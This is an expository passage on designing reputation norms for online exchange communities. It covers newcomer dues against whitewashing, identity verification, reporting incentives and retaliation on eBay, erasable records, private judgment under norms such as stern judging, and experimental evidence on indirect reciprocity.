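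The alternative is to start newcomers with a bad label, so that Ben gains nothing by rejoining. But this raises the share of members with a bad label from 18 to 28 percent, because it adds the 10 percent who have just joined, and trade falls from 82 to 72 percent of its maximum. The loss is smaller under consistent standing, because members with a bad label serve one another. Under that rule, members answer 80 percent of requests if newcomers start as bad, compared with 85 percent if they start as good.

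When Zhang and colleagues compared four possible starting labels for newcomers, the highest was best only when favours took little effort. When favours took more effort but cooperation was still possible, the best starting label in their example dropped straight to the lowest. It rose again as new identities became harder to obtain.

Softer punishments do not necessarily reduce the temptation to rejoin. With punishment by chance at a cost of 1, fewer members have a bad label, but those who do would gain 11.3 from a new identity, slightly more than before. Xiao and van der Schaar argue that their design resists whitewashing because good and bad members end up with nearly equal payoffs. But those payoffs are averages per period, while a new account is a single expense. Over a member's whole time in the community, the difference in payoffs must exceed the cost of a favour to deter members from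 refusing one.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) is the standard analysis of this problem. In its model, randomly matched members play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator earns −1. A share α of members leaves each period, and everyone can see the full history of every account.

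If members cannot change accounts, a simple rule works almost perfectly. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with members who followed the rule last period, and defects against everyone else. The rule fails if members can open new accounts for free, because anyone can defect and return as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to impose dues on newcomers, who cooperate with established members even though those members sometimes defect on them. Members of the same kind cooperate with each other. The dues need only offset the 1 that a member gains by defecting. When dues are imposed, a member who has defected and returned as a newcomer loses 2 if matched with an established member, or 1 if matched with another newcomer, whom an established member could have exploited. If a tenth of members leave each period (α = 0.1) and mistakes are rare, established members have to impose dues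 in about 58 percent of periods. The average loss is α/(2 − α), or 5.3 percent of full cooperation. Each member loses about half a unit over a lifetime in the community, so the burden is slight in a stable community and heavy in one that people pass through quickly.

In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which newcomers are treated worse than established members. Established members must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and return under a new name. Since an honest newcomer looks exactly like a returning cheat, both have to be treated worse. Greater patience doesn't help, because it doesn't distinguish them. The least wasteful way to create the difference is for established members to take advantage of newcomers, since they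 then gain part of what newcomers lose.

Charging dues only after a period in which someone misbehaved would spare few newcomers in a large community. In a community of 10,000 with one slip per thousand actions, only about one period in 22,000 has no slips.

Dues for newcomers are common in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers at once. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

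Their idea of charging dues only part of the time makes a great difference in the donation game. Starting newcomers as bad under stern judging does so much harm because providers refuse them every time. This makes a good label worth 10 more than a bad one, when a gap of 2.31 is enough to deter a provider whose cost is 1 from refusing. If the platform instructs providers to serve a random three in four of the requests from newcomers and other members with a bad label, the gap falls to 2.5. The later loss from refusing falls to 1.08, which is still just above the provider's cost.

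| Stern judging with | Requests answered | What a new identity is worth to a bad member |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers starting as good | 82% | 10 |
| Newcomers starting as bad | 72% | 0 |
| Newcomers starting as bad, three in four bad-label requests served | 93% | 0 |

Even the smallest dues that work reduce the community's trade by about 2.3 percentage points. If members were perfectly patient, the loss would still be about 1.9 points.

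Newcomers could also do extra work instead of going without help. Refusing a newcomer deprives them of 10 to save the helper 1, whereas asking them to answer an extra question takes 1 from them and gives someone else 10. About ten extra favours would offset what Ben gains from a new account when newcomers start as good. Extra work is better than refusal wherever requests are waiting for answers, but it is likely to drive away someone who arrives with one urgent question and no relevant expertise.

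*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* reaches a harsher conclusion about welcoming strangers. Feldman and Chuang model a contest between discriminators, who help members with a good image score and help strangers with probability p, and whitewashers, who never help and change identity after every exchange. Discriminators can win only if p is below one half, and they may lose even then. The exact threshold deserves little weight because it depends on half of the discriminators starting with a good score in the model. Their scores also fall whenever they refuse a stranger, which would not happen under a rule that allows justified refusals.

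### Making identities costly or verified

If a new account costs enough, newcomers can start with a good reputation without first accepting worse treatment. Feldman and Chuang calculate the cost needed when members play tit-for-tat, copying what the other player did last time. In a prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, where the next round's payoff is weighted by 0.9, an account must cost more than 2/0.9, or about 2.2, to keep out members who defect and change accounts after every exchange. If accounts are free, these members do better than those playing tit-for-tat.

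An entry fee is the simplest way to impose such a cost. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee itself wastes nothing, because the money is only transferred. But a fee large enough to deter rich members from cheating will keep poor ones out. In their illustration, wealthy members care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do, so the fee would have to exceed 100, while membership is worth at most 10 to a poor member. If the fees are paid out to existing members, people may stay just to collect them, and those who expect a short stay never recover what they paid. A tedious registration process excludes fewer people for lack of money, but it wastes everyone's time.

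The other approach is to limit each person to one account. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to receive one virtual identity each. Friedman and Resnick suggest a similar guarantee through cryptography, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier:

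1. Ana creates a new pseudonym and disguises it mathematically, as if sealing it in an envelope lined with carbon paper.
2. She sends it to an intermediary with proof of her real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that she has not had one before and signs the envelope, and the signature passes through to the pseudonym inside.
4. Ana removes the disguise and joins the community with a signed pseudonym that even the intermediary cannot trace to her.

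People could still join with an ordinary account, but others would refuse to help them. Since honest members have no reason to decline the certificate, nearly full cooperation becomes possible again without dues. However, an intermediary could guess who is who from the timing unless members wait before using their pseudonyms, and some people will borrow a relative's identity. The designer must also decide how many sites share one identifier. Sharing it across more sites makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also connects activities that people want to keep apart, such as a support group for alcoholics and an auction account.

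Requiring members to verify their real names can harm honest people more than cheats. Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper report about a support group for parents of premature babies. After a girl had deceived the group for months, its members agreed to provide information showing that they were such parents. Many existing members stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. Support groups for people with AIDS could hardly function if members had to give up their anonymity to join.

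For an ordinary service community, a designer can compare the burden of dues with that of identity checks. The community loses b − c each time a provider turns away an honest newcomer. On the example site, the smallest dues that work mean refusing a newcomer's first request about 23 percent of the time, a loss of roughly 2.1 per newcomer, or twice the effort of answering a question. That loss is too small to justify checking passports, and an email confirmation with light dues is probably enough.

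The hospitality exchange described earlier is different, because turning away a guest there destroys 30 euros of value and 30 percent of members are new each year. To deter refusals without any control on identities, hosts would have to turn away about four in five requests from newcomers and members with a bad label, and only 70 percent of all requests would be accepted. If each person could have only one account and newcomers started with a good label, 94 percent would be accepted. Turning newcomers away destroys about 24 euros of value per newcomer, so an identity check is better if it costs less than that, counting the applicant's time and the people it scares away. Hosts may want a check anyway, because they let strangers sleep in their homes.

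## Getting accurate reports and shared judgments

The conditions for a sustainable norm assume that requesters accurately tell the platform what providers did, apart from random mistakes, and that all members see the same label. In practice, a requester may have reasons to stay silent or lie, and two members who read the same profile may form different opinions of its owner.

### Why a requester might not report

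Suppose Ana has answered Ben's question. His report will change her label but not his, and in a large community it has practically no effect on how anyone treats him later. Ho, Zhang and colleagues conclude from this in *Towards Social Norm Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* that members have no incentive to report dishonestly. But by the same argument Ben has no incentive to report honestly either, and if filling in the form takes any effort, a self-interested requester will leave it blank.

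Real people report far more often than that. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied some 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found that about 70 percent of buyers and sellers had left a rating. In their laboratory experiment, buyers rated about 80 percent of sellers even though every rating cost a small fee.

Some requesters still won't report, so the platform has to decide how to interpret a missing report. Suppose that the example community uses stern judging and that 70 percent of requesters report, whether or not they got help.

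| If the requester is silent, the platform | Members with a bad label | Requests answered | Later loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the provider followed the norm | 12.6% | 87% | 3.02 |
| Leaves the provider's label as it was | 17.3% | 83% | 3.86 |
| Assumes the provider broke the norm | 39.6% | 60% | 3.02 |

With full reporting the later loss is 4.32, so missing reports weaken the threat under every rule. Leaving a label unchanged when no report arrives weakens it least, because a bad label then lasts until somebody reports. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, prove that in a model without discounting or turnover, the longer life of each label exactly offsets the lower chance that an act is reported. If only half of all acts are reported, a label lasts twice as long and is worth twice as much, so the condition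 for cooperation doesn't change.

Missing reports do more damage when one outcome is reported less often than the other. Suppose 70 percent of requesters who got help report it, but only a third of those who were refused do. Under the first rule in the table, the later loss from refusing falls to 0.91, which is less than the cost of a favour, so the norm fails. Where each request goes to one provider, the platform can avoid this by recording a refusal itself when the provider clicks "decline". Requesters then need to report only whether promised help arrived.

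A platform can also require members to report if they want to stay in good standing. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, modelled communities in which keeping track of others takes effort and some members leave that work to others. Cooperation became stable over a broad range of conditions once the norm gave those members a bad image, so that others refused to help them. A website can do the equivalent by holding a member's next request until they have reported on the last one. This gets members to report, though not necessarily carefully.

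### Retaliation on eBay

Requesters may also fear a bad review in return. In the system that Bolton and colleagues studied, buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. A member's score combined the ratings they had received as a buyer and as a seller. Since about 65 percent of members had both bought and sold, a bad rating from an angry seller could hurt a buyer's own sales later.

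Both partners left a rating in 64 percent of transactions, compared with the 49 percent expected if they had decided independently. Their ratings also tended to match, but a sale that goes wrong can annoy both people, so matching alone is weak evidence that they were responding to each other. The order in which they rated is stronger evidence. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Where both ratings were bad or neutral, the seller had rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had just given them one, and after about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

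Open retaliation was rare, at less than 1.2 percent of the transactions that both sides rated, because buyers had learned to avoid provoking it by keeping quiet or waiting for the seller to rate first. Ratings were hardly ever negative, so they gave the next buyer little information. Two thirds of members had a perfect record, but Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 percent of transactions.

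Reciprocity also helped by getting many satisfactory sales onto the record. Sellers left a rating 87 percent of the time if the buyer had already left one, and 51 percent of the time otherwise, and many wrote to buyers promising a good rating in return for one. A redesign that removed all reciprocity might therefore have brought in more complaints but less praise.

Bolton and colleagues compared two redesigns in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, a seller auctioned an item to three buyers, took the winner's money and then chose how much of the promised quality to deliver. The seller and the winner could then rate each other in one of three ways.

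| Rating system | Buyers who rated | Sellers who rated | Gain in market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, as on eBay | 80% | 60% | – |
| Blind: neither sees the other's rating before giving their own | 68% | 34% | 16%, not statistically significant |
| Open, plus a detailed rating by the buyer that the seller cannot answer | 77% | 57% | 27% |

Under both redesigns, buyers rated goods of middling quality more harshly, and a seller's score became a better predictor of conduct. When a seller had a score of 10, the chance of receiving high quality was about 50 percent in the open system and about 80 percent in the two redesigned systems.

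eBay introduced the detailed buyer ratings in spring 2007. It showed sellers only their average, so that they could not tell who had given which score. Some buyers promptly used the new ratings to say what they dared not say openly. About 15 percent of those who gave the lowest detailed score still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4 percent of these buyers, compared with 47 percent of those whose public rating was negative as well. In 2008 eBay went further and switched to a system in which only sellers are rated, which Wolitzky puts down to the same worry about retaliation.

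A community that exchanges advice can copy the 2008 rule without losing much, because the norm applies only to the provider's conduct. A hospitality exchange can't, because guests may also behave badly and hosts need to be able to report it. Its platform should hold each report until both are submitted or a deadline passes. The freelance site RentACoder switched to such a system in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The deadline should be short, because a member who expects a bad report can delay its publication by not submitting their own.

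### Threats and bought praise

One-way reporting ends retaliation by providers but lets requesters threaten them with false complaints. eBay sellers told Bolton and colleagues that some buyers used the threat of a bad rating as blackmail, though this seemed to be a much smaller problem than misconduct by sellers. In the example community, Ana would lose 4.32 in later help after a false complaint, the same as after a real refusal. Ben could therefore demand up to four extra favours in return for an honest report. He would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, because the report doesn't affect his own label.

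The choice of norm can reduce this power a little. Under the norms "simple standing" and "staying", a provider's label doesn't depend on how they treat a member with a bad label. The platform therefore doesn't need to ask members with bad labels for reports, so they can't threaten anyone with a bad report.

False praise is harder to detect because nobody complains about it. A provider who expects a bad label after just refusing someone would gain up to 7.2 from a report that restored the good label, and a friend would lose nothing by making that report. In eBay's first system, from 1996, any member could rate any other without having traded with them. By 2000 eBay accepted only ratings tied to a transaction. The score also counted each trading partner only once, and from 2005 eBay disregarded ratings from accounts that left the site soon afterwards. On its Chinese site, ratings from buyers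 who had not proved their identity didn't count towards a seller's reputation.

Fake accounts are mainly a danger where members choose their partners. If Ben opens ten extra accounts in a community of 10,000 and the platform assigns requests at random, the chance that a request from one of them reaches his main account in a given period is about one in a thousand. On a hospitality exchange, where guests choose their hosts, he can have all ten accounts pose as guests of his main account. If the platform counts only one report from each pair of members, he needs a new account for every favourable report, but this helps only as far as new accounts are hard to get.

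Friends with genuine accounts could still praise one another, and limiting praise may help. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020) tested in a laboratory whether people trust reputation more when it is scarce, and found that scarcity helped. If each member can give only a few commendations a year, giving one to a friend leaves one fewer for a stranger who deserves it.

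When false information becomes common, people may stop using information from others. In two computational studies in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021), players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's, and they tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. That leaves only personal experience, which cannot sustain cooperation in a large community.

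### Records that members can erase

Honest reports are useless if the people they describe can remove them. A numerical example illustrates the argument behind Pei's result on erasable records. Suppose Ana values a benefit next period at 0.8 times the same benefit now and hardly expects to leave. The best possible record would bring her a benefit of 10 every period without any work, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. The worst record is worth 0, since she can always refuse everybody.

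Ana can delete the latest entry and return to her previous record, so the value of her record never falls. She therefore gives up 1 to do a favour only if this makes her record worth at least 1.25 more next period. Because the value lies between 0 and 50, it can rise by that much at most 40 times. She therefore does at most 40 favours, and if she stays for 1,000 periods, she helps on at most one occasion in 25. Greater patience doesn't restore cooperation. Pei proves that long-lived members either seldom help while their record is poor or mostly reach the best record, where they have no reason to help.

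When members stay for a moderate time, some cooperation is possible, but only in dilemmas where one member's effort matters less if the other is already working. Economists call such efforts substitutes. For example, when two members share a shift answering urgent messages, one member's work matters a great deal if the other does nothing but adds little if the other is already working. Pei divides members into juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have done so at least once. Seniors do nothing on any shift. Juniors always work alongside a senior and only sometimes alongside another junior. A junior works in order to become a senior, and is willing to work beside an idle partner because that is when the effort matters most.

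If members stay too long, the community fills up with seniors and few juniors are left to do the work, so becoming a senior is no longer attractive. Cooperation is therefore greatest at intermediate lifespans, whereas in most repeated games a longer future can only help.

The other familiar result that reverses concerns complements, where working is easier or more worthwhile if the partner works too. Clark and colleagues' result for permanent records that count only a member's own defections required complements. In that system, members with the best records cooperate, so rewarding them means cooperating with cooperators. When records can be erased, the members with the best records always defect, so rewarding them means cooperating with defectors. If efforts are complements, anyone willing to do that is willing to cooperate with everybody, so a good record brings no extra benefit.

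Pei proves that in the donation game, which lies on the border between substitutes and complements, members never cooperate in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in how they value payoffs. Charging a little for deletion doesn't help, because his main result also holds when erasing has a small cost.

A platform's rules can accidentally encourage retaliation against bad ratings. Under eBay's old rules, two trading partners could agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. A seller who received a bad rating could give one in return, which made the buyer more likely to agree to withdraw both. Letting members reply to a bad rating gives them a hearing without creating this incentive to retaliate.

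### How one misreading splits a community

Members may interpret the same report differently, even when every report is true and permanent. On a hospitality exchange, each host judges a guest's reviews independently, and one host may mistake a joke for a complaint. Game theorists call such independent judgment private assessment.

In a hypothetical group of five, every member follows stern judging, sees every exchange and thinks well of the others. Ben helps Carla, but Ana misreads the exchange as a refusal, so only she thinks Ben is bad. After that, nobody makes another mistake.

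| What happens next | What Ana concludes | What everybody else concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks Ana for help, and she refuses | She rightly refused a bad member | Ana is bad: she refused a good member |
| Dev helps Ben | Dev is bad: he helped a bad member | Dev is good |
| Ana asks Carla for help, and Carla refuses | Carla is bad: she refused a good member | Carla rightly refused a bad member |
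| Ella helps Dev | Ella is bad: she helped a bad member | Ella is good |

Ana now thinks badly of all four, and they think badly of her. Each side sees the other's refusals to help as unjustified. When the four help each other, Ana judges them badly for that too, because stern judging condemns helping people who are in bad standing. The split is permanent, although everyone has applied the same rule correctly.

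Events need not go this way. If Ben had helped Dev before anything else happened, Ana would have seen him help a good member and changed her mind. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, calculated the odds. In a community of N members, stern judging recovers from a single disagreement with probability 1 − 1/N, which is 80 percent for five members and 98 percent for fifty. The average number of exchanges until it recovers is

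N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) − N,

or about 175 in a community of fifty.

That is too slow unless mistakes are very rare. If 90 percent of a community of fifty observe each exchange, and each observer has a 5 percent chance of misreading it, each exchange produces more than two new misreadings on average. About 400 would accumulate in the time it takes to repair one.

Stern judging works badly when members judge each other privately, because it spreads every disagreement. If two observers disagree about the requester, they always reach opposite verdicts on the provider, whether the provider helps or refuses. Under simple standing, both observers judge any provider who helps as good, so only refusals spread the disagreement. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, members who followed stern judging ended up with random opinions of everybody. But Peña and colleagues found that stern judging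 was among the most stable norms when labels were public.

### Which norms survive private judgment

Hilbe and colleagues then tested each of the leading eight norms against only two other strategies, always serving and always refusing. The population had 50 players, and each act of serving had a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Players observed each exchange with 90 percent probability, misread 5 percent of what they saw and never compared opinions. Occasionally a player copied someone who was earning more, and very rarely a player switched strategy at random. The table combines these results with the analysis of recovery from a single disagreement.

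| Norm | Chance of recovering from one disagreement (50 members) | Recovery time grows in proportion to | Share of time the population follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 100% | N | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | 100% | N log N | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | 100% | N | 0.5% |
| L4 | Almost 100% | N | 0.1% |
| L5 | 100% | N log N | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 98% | N log N | 0% |
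| L7, staying | Almost 100% | N | 24% |
| L8, judging | 98% | N log N | 50%, but without any cooperation |

Simple standing recovers faster than consistent standing but almost never prevails, so quick recovery is evidently not enough. A shared weakness of the norms from L3 to L6 is that they give a good label to a bad member who refuses another bad member, so people who always refuse can regain good labels by refusing each other. In a population divided equally between the norm's followers, people who always serve and people who always refuse, followers of simple standing considered 31 percent of the constant refusers good, compared with 50 percent under stern judging.

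Standing and staying avoid this weakness but approve of helping bad members, so the population goes through the same cycle as under image scoring. Under judging, everyone comes to think everyone else is bad, and nobody helps.

Consistent standing does best, but even when it was common, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 percent. It could resist invasion only when the benefit of cooperation was moderate, because a small benefit let in people who always refuse to help and a large one let in people who always help. In some simulations, norms that differed from consistent standing in a single judgment could also invade it. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, likewise found that private judgment made cooperation unstable and reduced the number of norms that could support it.

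The model makes cooperation harder by assuming that players never talk, but easier by assuming that they see nearly everything, which nobody on a large site does.

### Giving everyone the same label

The most effective remedy is for the platform to work out one label for each member and show it to everyone. The label can still be wrong, but everyone will be working from the same one. If the platform wrongly marks Ben as bad, Ana refuses to help him, everyone else agrees that she was right to, and Ben regains his good label with his next favour. This is an ordinary report error, which the earlier conditions already allow for.

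A reputation label works only if members go by it. If the profile also shows old reviews, providers will read them and reach their own verdicts. A platform can instead tell a provider, when a request arrives, whether declining it will count against them, so they don't have to guess how others will see a refusal.

Members sometimes know things the platform doesn't. If Ben was rude to Ana in a private message, she may have good reason to refuse him even though his label is good. But if the norm excused refusals based on private knowledge, anyone could claim such knowledge to excuse any refusal. The platform should ask Ana to report the incident and should let her block further requests from Ben, so that she can avoid him without hurting her own label.

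### Comparing opinions

In communities that have no operator, or don't want one judging members, members can align their opinions by talking. Hilbe and colleagues cite experimental evidence that gossip can change people's beliefs and align their behaviour even when they have all seen the same act. They suggest that norms that fail under private judgment may sustain full cooperation when members share and discuss what they know, though their model doesn't include discussion.

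Gossip can make opinions more accurate. If three observers each independently misread an act 5 percent of the time and go with the majority, they are wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time. But agreement matters more than accuracy. If everyone adopted Carla's opinion of each exchange, they would agree on which refusals were justified, even though her 5 percent of mistakes would remain. Carla would in effect be doing the platform's job, and members would have to trust her not to favour her friends.

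Gossip has the same problems as other reports, since people can lie. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that public gossip among self-interested AI agents built on language models increased cooperation and isolated persistent defectors. They also proved that such gossip can sustain cooperation among players who are patient enough, although everyone always defecting is still an equilibrium.

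### Tolerating a single bad impression

Members who don't share a label or talk to each other can still avoid most disagreements about reputation by not reacting to one bad act. Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) showed that people can come to agree without a central authority if they judge others on several observations and overlook some bad ones. For example, Ana might look at Ben's last two exchanges and call him good if he helped in at least one. If she has a 5 percent chance of misreading each exchange, she has a 1 in 400 chance of wrongly condemning someone who always helps, compared with 1 in 20 if she looked at only one exchange. But she has an almost 10 percent chance of wrongly approving of someone who always refuses, and she will often approve of someone who refuses every other request.

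Graded scores work in much the same way. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which each player keeps a private score for every other player, for instance from −5 to 5. An act the norm approves of raises the score by one, and an act it condemns lowers it by one. A player counts as good if the score is 0 or more. If Ben's score with Ana is 4 and she misreads one of his favours, it drops to 3 and she still helps him. The others never see her refuse someone they consider good, so the chain of mutual condemnation doesn't start.

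With scores like these, all of the leading eight norms recover from a single disagreement at least as reliably as with two labels, and in fewer steps. Recovery time grows only in proportion to community size, even under stern judging. Four of the eight norms kept cooperation well above 75 percent when players misread 10 percent of what they saw, twice the error rate in the main simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. Players were also much better at identifying those who always refuse to cooperate.

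Designers should be careful with this result because the rivals in these simulations either always serve or always refuse. A more calculating member could exploit the tolerance. Someone with a score of 5 can refuse five good requesters in a row and still count as good. By alternating between serving and refusing, they can do half the work indefinitely and never lose anyone's help. The four-label system with a drop of one has the same weakness, and could deter refusals only when favours took almost no effort. A score that falls by more than it rises would leave less room for such behaviour, but it would react more strongly to mistakes.

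### Letting a label lapse to unknown

Forgetting a bad impression after a while and treating the member as unknown would limit the harm it does, but can also undermine cooperation. In Kim and Murase's model of a community with public labels, providers can identify a requester's label only some of the time, and otherwise see "unknown". Full cooperation requires members to help unknown requesters as well as good ones, so a provider who refuses to help is worse off only when others can see the resulting bad label. If errors are rare, the chance that the label is visible must then exceed c/b, the same condition that Nowak and Sigmund found for image scoring. Providers could sustain cooperation under a wider range of conditions if they could also punish bad requesters by giving up something of their own to take something from them.

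So forgetting makes cooperation harder when members already agree. This model can't show whether it would help members who disagree, because all its members see the same labels. Forgetting would at least end a permanent split like Ana's, since she would eventually treat the other four as unknown and help them again.

When a report is disputed, as when Ben says that Ana refused him and Ana says that she helped, the platform should leave Ana's old label in place until a moderator has looked at the case. If disputes automatically reset the label to "unknown", anyone who refused could avoid a bad label by disputing the report, and would have a reason to, because an unknown label brings help and a bad one doesn't. The platform should reserve "unknown" for errors it has found itself, such as a batch of reports lost in a software fault.

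## Testing the norm against how people behave

The players in the models help because refusing would leave them worse off later. Real members have rarely made that calculation, so a norm that works in the models can still fail in practice. It works only if people favour requesters with good records and make some effort to keep their own records good. Under a norm that excuses justified refusals, they must also not hold those refusals against others. Researchers have tested all these conditions with people, mostly students in laboratories.

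### Requests from people with and without a record of helping

The field test closest to a hospitality exchange is van Apeldoorn and Schram's *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (2016). They ran it in an online community of 5.5 million members who give one another a free service when travelling. They leave the community unnamed because it prefers not to take part in research.

They set up eight profiles, using the names and photographs of eight real people who had agreed. Half the profiles showed a history of providing the service and half showed none. Each half had a Dutch woman, a Dutch man, an Israeli woman and an Israeli man. Each profile carried ten references in nearly identical words. Supposed past guests praised the person as a provider on the profiles with a history, and supposed friends praised him or her as a person on the others.

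The researchers then sent 189 requests to randomly chosen members who had logged in during the previous two weeks and had not marked themselves as unavailable. The table shows how many agreed in their first reply.

| Profile | With a history of serving | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch woman | 8 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Dutch man | 7 of 28 | 3 of 25 |
| Israeli woman | 4 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Israeli man | 8 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
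| All | 27 of 96 (28.1%) | 12 of 93 (12.9%) |

Another 10 members in the first group and 9 in the second answered "maybe". Profiles with a history also got more replies of any kind, 53 percent against 41 percent.

The gap of 15 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. If the 189 decisions were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 27 points. They were not quite independent, because each profile belonged to one person. The two Dutch women differed in their faces as well as their histories, and the gap between them accounts for much of the result. Without them, acceptance was 29 percent against 17 percent, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

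The experiment also ended early. The researchers sent the requests between 8 and 13 May 2013 and had considered sending more, but on 14 May the webmaster deleted all eight profiles for using the community for purposes other than intended. By then the average request had been waiting only three to five days, so some members did not have time to answer. Because the researchers had alternated between profiles, the deletion affected both groups about equally, so it probably lowered both acceptance rates without creating the gap.

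Trust is the main rival explanation, because someone who has served ten strangers and earned their praise may seem a safer guest. Van Apeldoorn and Schram left out references about the person's conduct as a guest, and worded the others so that they would sound more credible coming from a friend. They acknowledge that providers may still have trusted the experienced profiles more.

Which explanation is right matters to a designer. A traveller can earn trust by being a good guest, without ever hosting anybody. If providers care only about trust, putting guest reviews on the profile would remove the advantage of having helped, and so the incentive to help.

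The experiment doesn't measure punishment either. The neutral profiles had never refused anyone, so they looked like newcomers, and members might treat a known refuser worse than a newcomer.

The researchers also checked for upstream reciprocity, or paying it forward. To estimate how much help each approached member had received, they counted the references that other providers had left on the member's profile. Members who had received more help were no more likely to accept, and the estimates were slightly negative. The count is a crude measure, though, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to test this.

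### How strongly members must favour good records

In the earlier calculations, everyone served requesters with good labels and nobody served the rest. If members discriminate less sharply, a good label is worth less. Under stern judging, the condition for providers to keep serving becomes

β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε) × b × (acceptance rate for good labels − acceptance rate for bad labels) ≥ c.

In the example community, with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, the gap in acceptance must be at least 23 percentage points. In the invented hospitality exchange, where hosting costs 20 euros and saves the guest 50, it must be at least 79 points.

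A gap of 15 points is far too small to sustain the exchange, even though travellers can send more than one request. If hosts decide independently, a traveller who writes to five of them would find at least one willing 81 percent of the time with a history of serving and 50 percent of the time without one. That 31-point gap is about the largest that any number of requests can produce at these rates. A host who refuses would then save 20 euros now and lose only about 8 later. So if the real community resembles the invented one, fear of a bad record can't be the reason most of its providers keep serving.

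### Rewarding helpers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can control what people know about one another. In Seinen and Schram (2006), *Social status and group norms*, participants met in random pairs, and the provider saw how often the requester had helped in up to six recent turns. Many providers took this into account. Standards for how often someone should have helped to deserve help became similar within each group but differed between groups. A threshold that members of one online community accept may therefore seem unfair in another.

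Those participants met the same people repeatedly, so some may have been returning or hoping for favours. To rule this out, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, never paired the same two people twice. Their 192 students played 14 rounds each, about half of them as provider. Help was worth $1.25 to the requester and cost the provider either $0.25 or $0.75. Some providers knew nothing about the requester. Others knew whether the requester had helped when last asked (first-order information), and a third group also knew how the person the requester had then helped or refused had behaved before (second-order information).

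People helped more when helping cost little, and they often helped even without any information. When helping was expensive, the two sessions with second-order information had the highest rates of help, followed by the two with first-order information and then the two with none. When helping cost little, second-order information again led to the most help, but first-order information did no better than none. The researchers suggest that people may help regardless of a person's record when it costs them little.

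Overall, providers helped 71 percent of requesters who had helped last time and 37 percent of those who had refused. This 34-point gap would be enough to sustain the norm in the example community. But some of the gap may come from differences between groups, because requesters in a generous group are more likely to have good records and providers there are more likely to help anyone.

### Helping for the sake of one's own record

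A provider who helps someone with a good record may be rewarding that person or trying to improve their own record. Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives by hiding half of the records. They ran five sessions, each with 16 students and 80 periods. Helping cost the provider 6 points and gave the recipient 15. Others could see each student's last five decisions as a provider during only the first or the last 40 periods.

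| | Requester's record visible | Requester's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's record visible | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| Provider's record hidden | 37% helped | 32% helped |

People were twice as willing to help when their own record was visible. Those whose records were hidden still helped people with better records more often, though they had nothing to gain from it. So people do want to reward helpers, but most of the extra help came from people looking after their own reputation. Of the 80 students, 64 helped more when their record was visible, and 20 helped only then.

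Something similar happens outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, Mujcic and Leibbrandt describe a 2013 study by Yoeli and others of a programme to prevent power cuts. Three times as many residents joined when their neighbours could see who had signed up.

The students also worked out how good a reputation was worth maintaining. The table shows the average return per period from keeping a given record, after subtracting the cost of helping.

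| Times helped in the last five turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net return in points | 0 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 1.39 | 2.42 | 1.92 |

A record of four out of five brought the highest earnings in every session, and it was also the most common visible record. People below four tended to help more, and people above it tended to help less. Graded scores that don't penalize an occasional refusal can therefore be exploited in practice, because students with no training in game theory learned to do so within 40 periods.

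Strategic students, who looked after their own record but ignored other people's, earned 1.23 times the average in their session. Students who rewarded helpers and cared little about their own record earned 0.69 times the average. Most of that difference comes from caring about one's own record, and the gap between students who rewarded helpers and all others was not statistically significant on its own. Still, Engelmann and Fischbacher argue that in an evolving population the strategic players would drive out those who reward helpers, and cooperation would eventually collapse.

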